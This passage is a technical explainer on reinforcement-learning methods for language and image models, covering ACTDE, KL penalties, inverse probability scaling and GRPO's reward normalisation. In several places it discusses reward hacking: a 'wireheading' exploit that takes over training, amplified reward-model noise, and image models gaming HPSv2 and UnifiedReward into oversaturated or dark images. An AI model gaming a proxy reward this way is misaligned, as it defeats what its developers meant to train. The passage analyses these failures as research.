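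An exploit that scores far above honest behaviour still takes over almost completely, because the reinforcement, though finite, is proportional to the proxy reward. The post considers a policy that already chooses "wireheading", tampering with its own reward, 99 per cent of the time. Wireheading earns a reward of 100 and pizza earns 10. The post gives the final probability of pizza under ACTDE as 0.02 per cent, but under its own rule with η = 1, the gap between the logits widens by 90 and that probability falls below 10⁻⁴¹.

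### The same end point from a KL penalty

A policy of this shape is familiar from training with a KL penalty. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^{r(a)/β} / Z,

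where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this formula as a lemma and concludes that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does.

Under the simplified update, ACTDE multiplies the starting probabilities by e^{αr/η}, so it ends at the same policy as training with a KL penalty of β = η/α. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change the final policy under either method. Multiplying all rewards by a factor above 1 moves the final policy further from the starting policy, and a factor between 0 and 1 keeps it closer.

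With a KL penalty, the policy settles at the maximum of an objective, and the gradient brings it back if something moves it away. ACTDE instead stops changing the policy once the critic's prediction errors reach zero. If updates on other prompts later shift these logits, a critic that already predicts the rewards produces no update to reverse the shift. ACTDE's result also depends on the critic's starting estimates, and the policy would learn nothing if those were already correct. The KL penalty, however, limits how far the policy moves only while the reference policy stays fixed. Resetting the reference to the current policy lets the policy move further from the original.

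A nonzero probability can still be tiny. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, in common settings, the penalised objective itself specifies a concentrated policy. By the formula, pizza's optimal share is about 1 in 22,000 when β = 0.1. When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and their ratio stays as it was in the reference policy, so an answer that was a hundred times rarer than an equally good one stays that much rarer.

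### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a very small transformer, a version of minGPT with three layers, an embedding dimension of 12 and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". It plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating after cooperating gives a reward of 0.5, defecting after cooperating gives 2, defecting after defecting gives −0.74, and cooperating after defecting gives −1.76. Rewards count half as much with each step into the future, which makes alternating between the two moves the best strategy. Without this discount, constant cooperation would earn more reward than alternating.

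PPO learned to alternate almost at once and put nearly all its probability on that strategy. Its results varied little between runs, with or without advantage whitening (centring the advantages and dividing by their standard deviation, normally over a batch).

The ACTDE runs did not settle on a single strategy, and they varied between trials. Over ten trials, the average probability of alternating rose above 90 per cent, then fell slowly to about 70 per cent after 10,000 epochs. Applying the softmax to the post's average returns predicts about 42 per cent for alternating and about 29 per cent each for constant cooperation and constant defection. The probabilities could be moving towards that mix or towards equality. Turner and Einhorn lean towards equality because of a trial with other payoffs. They say this would be disappointing, since the policy would then in effect no longer reflect the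 reward.

ACTDE was also sensitive to the form of the critic's loss, to whether the critic shared gradients with the policy, and to whitening. ACTDE works by letting the advantages shrink as the critic learns. Whitening divides them by their standard deviation, which enlarges them again, so even tiny prediction errors produce full-sized updates and the total reinforcement no longer has the limit r/η.

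The experiment shows that the choice of baseline can change the end point of training for a small network. It is much weaker evidence for the predicted end point. Turner had not analysed tasks with several steps, where he thought unlimited growth might still occur. The planned comparison on larger language models never took place. Einhorn's code ran on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the models failed to learn the text adventure games chosen as the test.

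Turner wrote most of the post some months before publishing it, partly because he believed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was responsible for mode collapse in language models. By publication, empirical evidence had persuaded him that RLHF was less responsible than he had thought, though he still considered the theoretical analysis correct under its assumptions.

### The objections to ACTDE

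A commenter rejected the post's diagnosis, arguing that the advantage is correctly defined and does not oscillate. The commenter said that the critic's estimate oscillates because its learning rate is fixed at 1, and that any fixed rate can produce such cases. The commenter blamed mode collapse on poor exploration, with the policy becoming greedy based on the few actions it has tried. Turner replied that the true advantage can also oscillate because it depends on the current policy, and that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate.

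The two-action calculation supports the commenter about the oscillation, since a steady critic produces the same average push. It gives less support to the other two explanations. Slowing the critic's learning rate does not remove the average push under the true gradient. Only decaying the policy's learning rate could stop the unlimited growth, and it would have to decay so fast that all future steps add up to a finite amount. Turner says in a footnote that a decaying schedule probably would stop the growth, but this cannot be right for the critic's rate. Better exploration does not help either, because the policy in the example has tried both words and concentrates on the one with the higher reward, which maximises expected reward.

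Exploration matters more for another of Turner's complaints. Suppose a party at a particular restaurant would earn a reward of 2, but the policy has rarely produced one. It may concentrate on weddings before it tries the restaurant party, as in the committal behaviour of the bandit studies. Turner adds that the usual advantage discourages exploration by penalising any new action that earns less reward than the current average. ACTDE has no such penalty once its estimates are accurate.

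Another objection is that some actions should disappear entirely. One commenter imagined a choice between saving a life for +10 and murder for −10, and a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a colleague. From an even start with η = 1, ACTDE would leave murder with a probability of about 2 in a billion. The action that might injure a colleague would keep a probability of about 1 in 24,000, so a busy warehouse robot would take it fairly often. The earlier commenter made the same point about ice cream and a slap in the face, arguing that a policy that still chooses at random once it is clear which is better will keep losing reward forever.

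Turner disagreed with that commenter. He argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than specifying what is best, and that training a system to reason correctly should not require strengthening one line of reasoning without limit. That may be true of a large network with many internal processes, but it does not address the robot example, where the concern is how often the harmful action occurs. A designer could make the penalty much larger, but would then have to choose reward sizes as carefully as if they were probabilities.

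A commenter asked whether ACTDE amounts to shrinking the reward for each repeated wedding. In the simplified example it does: the advantages of successive weddings are 1, 1−η, (1−η)² and so on, the same as if there were no baseline and the reward shrank by a fixed fraction each time. A second question was whether the method is the same as training the network's next-to-last layer to predict rewards and then turning those predictions into probabilities to sample from. Turner agreed that the two are equivalent in the tabular case if the starting policy is uniform. The telescoping sum shows that the logits are then the critic's estimates divided by η/α.

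Baselines that depend on the action were not new either. According to one commenter, an earlier method called Q-Prop used them to reduce noise and added a correction to keep the average update unchanged. A later study traced Q-Prop's benefit to a bug that normalised the advantages but not the correction term.

### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the objective instead of the baseline. They follow the average softmax update for any number of outcomes and find that the log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

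pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. For two outcomes this is again 2p(1−p) times the reward difference. They focus on the factor p: a common outcome appears in more samples, so it collects more updates, which makes it more common still.

The equation does not support two of their conclusions. They describe the divergence as exponential, but with two outcomes the ratio grows only roughly in proportion to t, because the advantages shrink as the policy saturates. They also claim that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal, but then every advantage is zero and the average update leaves the policy unchanged.

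The claim does hold when some worse outcome remains. Suppose two answers earn 1 and a third earns 0, with starting probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Both good answers have the same positive advantage, but the first starts out more probable, so its probability grows faster. By the time the worthless answer has fallen to about 1 in 3,000, the good answers have split about 90 to 10, even though they earn the same reward. This seems to explain lost variety better than Turner's account, in which the critic's estimates swing. A KL penalty of fixed strength does limit the drift, contrary to Turner's claim that it only opposes a collapse the objective makes inevitable.

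Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The average change in a logit becomes

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ,

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. For "wedding" and "party" that means 67 and 33 per cent. In practice they estimate the probability by counting how often an outcome appears in a GRPO group, and they set a floor under the estimate so that rare outcomes do not get enormous weights.

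In a group of 16 with twelve copies of answer A and four of answer B, each with a reward of 1, the scaled reward is 1.33 for each copy of A and 4 for each copy of B. The group mean is 2, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. Above the floor, extra copies of an answer in the same group don't increase that answer's total reward. A repeated reward does wear off here, but only relative to the current group, and it recovers when the answer becomes rare.

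In the main test, the researchers trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers each. There are three kinds of puzzle, in which the model must find causal graphs that fit some observations, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial table. A valid answer earned 1 and anything else 0. The researchers measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is a rival method that trains the policy to match a distribution set by the rewards.

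| Share of valid answers recovered | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

Sinha and colleagues' conference slides give GRPO's score on the blocks as 26.9 per cent, a small discrepancy compared with the gap of nearly 60 points.

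The method is sensitive to the group size and the floor. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent across fifteen combinations of the two, and the headline figure is the best of these. The worst combination used groups of four and barely beat plain GRPO. Any answer that appears in a group of four has a frequency of at least one quarter, so the estimate is too coarse to correct much.

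The researchers also trained a chemical language model to propose drug molecules that bind to a SARS-CoV-2 protein and that chemists could make. They compared the method with REINVENT, an established algorithm, over three runs with a limit of 10,000 evaluations. The new method found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with REINVENT's 5,695, and 1,580 scoring above 0.85, compared with 418. On a harder version that allowed only certain reactions and half as many evaluations, the new method found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one.

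These tests measure variety, with the reward taken as given. If the proxy is flawed, an exploit that earns 100 against 10 for honest work would end at 91 per cent probability, a far milder outcome than under ACTDE. But the scaling also multiplies the reward for rare outputs. An exploit that appears once in a group of 16 would get up to 16 times its normal reward, so training would pick it up sooner.

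The scaling also requires rewards with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to both rewards in the wedding example changes the target from 67 and 33 per cent to about 51 and 49. A reward model fitted to comparisons produces scores with no natural zero, so the target would depend on an arbitrary constant. Neither ACTDE nor a KL penalty has this problem.

Counting also fails when outcomes almost never repeat exactly, as with images. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by a measure of how many similar outcomes the group contains. In a navigation task with four equally good regions, GRPO ended up entirely in one region, while the scaled version put 24 to 26 per cent of its outcomes in each. The scaled version's average reward was lower, 4.59 against 6.96, because it spread out around all four regions while GRPO stayed close to the peak of one.

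## Training on right-or-wrong answers: what dividing by the spread changes

In mathematics training, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The reward then has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so GRPO's baseline and divisor both depend only on p and change as the model improves.

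### How much each prompt counts

Suppose a share m of the answers in a group is correct. Centring gives each correct answer an advantage of 1−m and each wrong answer an advantage of −m. Let s₊ be the average of ∇log π over the correct answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. The group's average update is then

m(1−m)s₊ − (1−m)m s₋ = m(1−m)(s₊ − s₋).

The difference s₊ − s₋ is the direction that favours correct answers over wrong ones, and the factor m(1−m) sets the size of the step. The group's standard deviation is √(m(1−m)), so dividing by it leaves

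√(m(1−m)) (s₊ − s₋).

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, compare the two weights in this form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the second formula is exact for groups of any size.

| Success rate p | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with centring only, p(1−p) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
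| Weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

With centring alone, a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time has about 13 times the weight of one it answers correctly 2 or 98 per cent of the time. Dividing by the spread reduces that ratio to 3.6. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this shift of weight towards very easy and very hard prompts a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves out the division.

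Evenly split prompts still get the largest updates under GRPO, though dividing by the spread reduces their relative lead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text for practitioners, describes GRPO as loudest on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of single answers but not of the whole update. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one has a normalised advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. But each correct answer then has an advantage of only 0.38, and the weight of the whole update is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the even split.

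The extra weight on hard prompts may be useful. Suppose a single logit controls the success rate on a prompt, as in the two-word example, and groups are large. At a learning rate of 1, raising the success rate from 2 to 50 per cent takes about 57 updates with centring alone and 14 when the centred rewards are also divided by their spread. Centring alone still takes 28 updates if its learning rate is doubled so that both methods take equal steps at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick saw the same pattern in a simulation of 6,000 such prompts, where GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

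### The objective behind the division

For a large group, the centred update is on average ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The division turns it into ∇p/√(p(1−p)). This is the gradient of a different objective F(p), whose slope must be F′(p) = 1/√(p(1−p)). The function with that slope is

F(p) = 2 arcsin √p,

as the chain rule confirms:

F′(p) = 2 · 1/√(1−p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p)).

If we ignore the clip and any KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, whereas centring alone maximises the average of p.

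The objective F rises from 0 at a success rate of p = 0 to π at p = 1. Improving from 50 to 52 per cent adds 0.04, while improving from 98 to 100 per cent adds 0.28, seven times as much. Improving from 0 to 2 per cent also adds 0.28. Each percentage point adds less than the one before until the success rate reaches 50 per cent. Beyond that, each adds more, which is the opposite of diminishing marginal reward.

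The push on a nearly solved prompt still fades, as in the two-word example, because √(p(1−p)) also goes to zero as p approaches 1, but dividing by the spread makes it fade more slowly. With a single logit, the error rate eventually falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t, provided that the groups are large enough to keep including wrong answers.

Groups are small in practice, which makes the slope of the objective vary much less with the success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the exact objective for any group size. For groups of eight, the slope rises from 1.86 at a 50 per cent success rate to 2.57 at 98 per cent and 2.65 at 100 per cent. The large-group formula gives 2 at 50 per cent, 7.1 at 98 per cent and infinity at 100 per cent. With groups of eight, gains near 100 per cent therefore count for only about two fifths more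 than gains at 50 per cent.

Weighting the answers differently changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective roughly the log odds, and that rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers and averages over them, makes it roughly log p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers, which they regard as effectively equivalent to a sampling rule used in training the language model Kimi 1.5. The slopes below assume large groups.

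| Weighting | Implied objective | Slope at 2% | Slope at 50% | Slope at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Division by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Division by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 51 | 4 | 51 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Division by the standard deviation, times the share of wrong answers | arcsin √p + √(p(1−p)) | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

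Only the last two rows have diminishing marginal reward over the whole range. The first, second, third and fifth rows all use the group mean as the baseline, which rises with the model's success, but their slopes near 100 per cent range from 0.14 to 51 because their scaling differs.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p. For a single prompt, they all rise with p, so they rank policies in the same order. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them. The choice can matter only when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or when training stops before the model has learned everything it could.

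### Groups that all agree

If all eight answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 1, every centred reward is zero and the group produces no update. The same happens if all eight are wrong. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero.

A group of G answers is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ, where p is the prompt's success rate. For groups of eight, this probability is below 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent but 85 per cent at a success rate of 2 or 98 per cent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups help most on prompts with success rates near 0 or 100 per cent. To get, on average,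 95 per cent of the update that a very large group would give, a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate needs 11 answers and one with a 5 per cent success rate needs 69.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, dropped these groups without replacing them, and the model reached a higher final success rate. Dropping them can help even though they have no gradient, because they no longer count in the batch average and so no longer shrink the update.

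In the groups that remain, the mean reward is a biased estimate of the success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this overestimates the advantage of correct answers to sufficiently easy prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error without removing it. For example, at a success rate of p = 0.98, mixed groups of eight nearly always contain one wrong answer. A correct answer in them has an average centred advantage of about 0.13, although its true advantage is 0.02. Including the discarded groups, where every advantage is zero, would have offset this overestimate. If training samples all prompts equally often, discarding unanimous groups therefore makes the overall step larger but doesn't change the relative weights of the prompts.

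### Does the division matter in practice?

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on questions from the MATH dataset and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length as well as the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens a quarter of the penalty per token of a 1,000-token one, which encourages long wrong answers. Removing this division probably explains most of the difference in length, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

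A cleaner test divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, which leaves the relative weights of the prompts at p(1−p). *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight answers per prompt, separate sets of 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard problems, and six benchmarks. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the group's.

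They also tested removing the batch-wide standard deviation. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on easy problems, but made little difference on hard ones. They explain that a model soon answers nearly all the easy problems correctly, so the standard deviation becomes tiny and dividing by it inflates the updates. The division makes the steps too large but doesn't change how prompts are weighted relative to each other.

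At larger scale the differences nearly disappear. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the Polaris-53K mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt. They compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, in runs of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). All three performed similarly, and the team chose the batch's standard deviation as theoretically sound and marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a similar test that used a minibatch instead of the batch. The three options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the growth of response length, and the team chose the minibatch version.

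*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a different task, expressing its uncertainty accurately. Removing the division by the spread raised the model's scores by 0.06 on average.

### The bias argument and the overfitting test

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims against dividing by the group's standard deviation, in *REINFORCE++*. Their method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. One version subtracts the batch mean, and another first subtracts the group mean.

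Their theoretical objection is that an answer's reward affects the standard deviation used to normalise it. They assume normally distributed rewards and write each reward as the true baseline plus an independent deviation εᵢ. Given εᵢ, the expected square of the group's standard deviation is a + bεᵢ² with b > 0, so an unusually high or low reward tends to increase its own divisor. The normalised advantage is therefore not proportional to the true one, even on average. In a large batch, a single reward hardly affects the divisor and the bias disappears.

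The proof does not cover rewards of 0 and 1, for which the problem is smaller. Davis and Recht show that, with these rewards, the average GRPO update on a prompt equals ∇p times a positive number that depends on p and the group size. The bias can therefore change the size of the update on a prompt but not its direction. With many possible reward values, the bias could also favour some answers over others.

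Hu and colleagues also ran several comparisons with GRPO. In one, they trained on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 competition. The others used Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, a Qwen2.5-Math base model trained on MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved problems with Python.

| Score | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
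| AIME 2024, the 30 training questions | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025 after training on those 30 questions | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Knights and Knaves, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500 after training on MATH | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 after training on MATH | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Python tool use, average of five benchmarks | 22.6 | 24.1 |

GRPO clearly fitted the 30 questions more closely, and within a few steps. The test scores are weaker evidence about generalisation, since 2.5 per cent is less than one question in thirty. With sixteen attempts per question, the reported scores are 0.4 and 40.0. The second is exactly sixteen times the single-attempt score, which is the highest value possible, so it needs confirmation. A comparison at equal training accuracy would also be fairer, because GRPO training may have continued long after the model had learned the questions.

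Most of these experiments changed more than the divisor. The reasoning tests seem to have used the version that subtracts the batch mean, in which a correct answer to an easy prompt keeps a positive advantage even when the whole group is correct. The tool-use test kept the group mean, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the standard deviation, but it also used a different estimate of the KL penalty. In that test, REINFORCE++ scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO on average, mostly because of the 2025 AIME, and slightly lower on the 2024 AIME.

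### Why the results differ

Hu and colleagues cite the large-scale comparison as confirmation of their method, although Khatri and colleagues describe the three options as similar. The difficulty of the training problems could explain much of the disagreement. Between success rates of 20 and 80 per cent, the centred weight varies only from 0.16 to 0.25 and the normalised weight from 0.4 to 0.5. If most prompts lie in this range, the division does little more than increase the step size. It matters more when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails on many prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on Big-Math, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the objective's total gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

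Khatri and colleagues also tried permanently removing a prompt once the model's success rate on it reached 90 per cent, and this raised the final success rate on held-out problems. They reason that such prompts stay easy and use computation but contribute little to learning. The arcsine objective gives these prompts extra weight. The experiment suggests that pursuing the last gains on nearly solved prompts is a poor use of training, though it does not directly test the effect of dividing by the spread.

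### What a reliable checker cannot test

All the mathematics experiments use a checker that is nearly always right about the final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that with such a checker they need not worry about the policy drifting to responses where the reward is inaccurate, so they dropped the KL penalty. GRPO's failure on the 2025 AIME was therefore ordinary overfitting, since the answers that earned the training reward were correct. None of these comparisons measures the gap between proxy reward and true reward, so they cannot show whether dividing by the group's standard deviation reduces or worsens over-optimisation.

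Even in mathematics, the final answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed many true-or-false questions from their training data because models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The checker can also reject a correct answer, for instance because of its format. If it rejects one answer in a group of eight correct ones, that answer's advantage is −0.88 with centring alone and −2.65 after dividing by the spread.

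## Noisy scores in chat and image models

Chat and image generation have no checker that returns 0 or 1, so developers train on a learned reward model, which gives each response a decimal score. Even when eight responses to one prompt are equally good, they rarely get exactly the same score. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small but not zero.

### Quality plus noise

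Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ,

where f is the true quality of the response and ε is the reward model's error, with variance τ². If the two are independent, the scores in a large group have a variance of Var(f) + τ². Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales quality and error by the same factor, so it does not change their proportions within the group. It does change how much the group counts relative to other groups.

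Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts. The quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second.

| | Responses differ in quality | Responses nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.005 | 0.112 |
| Share of the variance that is noise | 1% | 80% |
| Typical push from noise, centring only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
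| Typical push from noise after dividing by the group's standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.89 |

In a batch with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, noise makes up 2 per cent of the variance of the centred advantages before the division and 40 per cent after it.

A reward model is a fixed network, and its errors often follow features of the response. Suppose it adds 0.1 to any answer with bullet points. This bonus hardly affects the ranking when answers differ greatly in quality, but it decides the ranking when they are equally good, and the division then scales it up to a full-sized update towards bullet points. Over thousands of prompts, these updates add up in the same direction, whereas errors drawn at random each time would average out and mainly slow training down. Amplified noise could therefore lead to reward hacking.

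Centring alone has a built-in protection against this. The average update for a prompt is E[(r − r̄) ∇log π], where r̄ is the mean score, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most

σᵣ · √E‖∇log π‖²,

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores for one prompt are a hundred times closer together than those for another, the most they can move the model is a hundred times less, for gradients of the same typical length. Dividing by σᵣ removes this limit. The bound doesn't guarantee that a wide spread is useful, since the spread could itself be noise. It also has a cost: a KL penalty does not shrink with σᵣ, so on prompts with close scores the penalty may outweigh the reward.

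### Removing the division in a chat model

Li and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using eight responses per prompt and the reward model Athene-RM-8B. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard v2.0. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, counts how many answers with different meanings a model gives to the same prompt.

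The comparison used three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The second multiplied that score by the share of the response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The third multiplied the score by a classifier's estimate of how many of the other responses differ in meaning from the one being scored.

| Reward | Divided by the group's standard deviation? | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
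|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Score alone | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Score × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Score × unusual wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Score × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Score × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The ninth, on ArenaHard, fell by 0.9 points, which is less than the margins of error of three to four points. With the score alone, the gain in variety was small. The model gave 5.28 distinct answers before training and 3.2 fewer afterwards, and the division accounts for only 0.2 of that loss.

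Each pair of runs differs only in the division, so this is the most direct test of normalisation with a learned reward. But Li and colleagues do not report the proxy reward for these runs. GPT-4o may have preferred the models trained without the division because they exploited the reward model less, or because they learned more of what it measures correctly. The results also seem to come from a single run per setting.

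Li and colleagues repeated the test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base and rewards of 0 and 1. The average score over four competition benchmarks was 23.4 per cent with the division and 23.5 per cent without it. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 53.4 per cent either way. They attribute the lack of difference to the noise-free rewards, which fits the formula. But the model, the task and the KL penalty also changed between the chat and mathematics runs, so the comparison can't show that noise caused the different results. Li and colleagues also expect the division to help when rewards are reliable, but it did not help in this test.

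### The "illusory advantage" in image models

The image models in the next two studies start from random noise and remove it step by step. To apply GRPO, researchers treat each step as an action and add randomness to it, so the same prompt leads to different images. The finished image's score sets the advantage for every step.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev this way with two reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, the score kept rising, but from around step 160 the images became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the images grew unnaturally dark.

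Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking in image models to what it calls illusory advantage. The reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by their small standard deviation, σᵣ, turns the tiny gaps into large advantages. The paper derives a gradient with the factor 1/σᵣ and concludes that the gradient grows as the scores move closer together. That overstates the effect, because the centred scores in the numerator shrink along with σᵣ. After the division, the mean square of the advantages is always 1, so a group with close scores affects the update about as much as any other group, when it should arguably affect it much less.

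*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the differences in the second set may be only noise.

Sun and colleagues show sets of images for the same prompts, with their CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1 scores, as evidence that narrow groups are typical. The scores are close together, but this is weak evidence because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying every CLIPScore by 100 would make the spread 100 times as large without changing GRPO's advantages. The spread needs to be compared with the reward model's error, which cannot be judged from example images. The same objection applies when Wang and colleagues suggest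 that HPSv2 leads to hacking earlier than UnifiedReward because its scores vary less within a group. The two models score on different scales and have different flaws.

### Replacing scores with win rates

The remedy in *Pref-GRPO* is to compare the images in a group two at a time. A judge model picks the better image of each pair, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

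wᵢ = (number of wins of image i) / (G − 1).

GRPO then centres these win rates and divides them by the group's standard deviation, as before. The judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was built to compare pairs of images. To separate the judge's effect from that of the win rates, the researchers also trained a version that kept the original UnifiedReward scores but converted them into win rates.

The main test was UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what its prompt describes. In a sample of 400, its judgements matched the majority view of five people 83 per cent of the time. GenEval also tests whether images match their prompts, while ImageReward predicts how much people would like an image.

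| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 led to over-optimisation, since the training score rose while scores on the two tests of prompt-following fell below the original model's. The ImageReward score still rose, so ImageReward either gives saturated images higher scores, as HPSv2 does, or was applied to a model from before the collapse. For UnifiedReward, the evidence of hacking is that the images became darker, although all three measures in the table improved.

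Converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates visibly reduced the drift towards dark images but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The new judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured improvement came from a better reward. None of the runs removed the division by the standard deviation either, so the study does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

The score-based version casts doubt on the explanation. If eight images have eight different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After centring and division, the advantages are ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, whatever the scores were. A group with meaningless score differences gets the same advantages as a group with real ones, so converting scores to win rates cannot have stopped small gaps from being amplified. The conversion did remove the extra reward for a large lead, because once an image beats all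 the others in its group, a higher score changes neither its reward nor the update. With ordinary GRPO, an image that scores far above seven similar ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65, compared with 1.53 here. Limiting the effect of large leads may explain the reduced drift.

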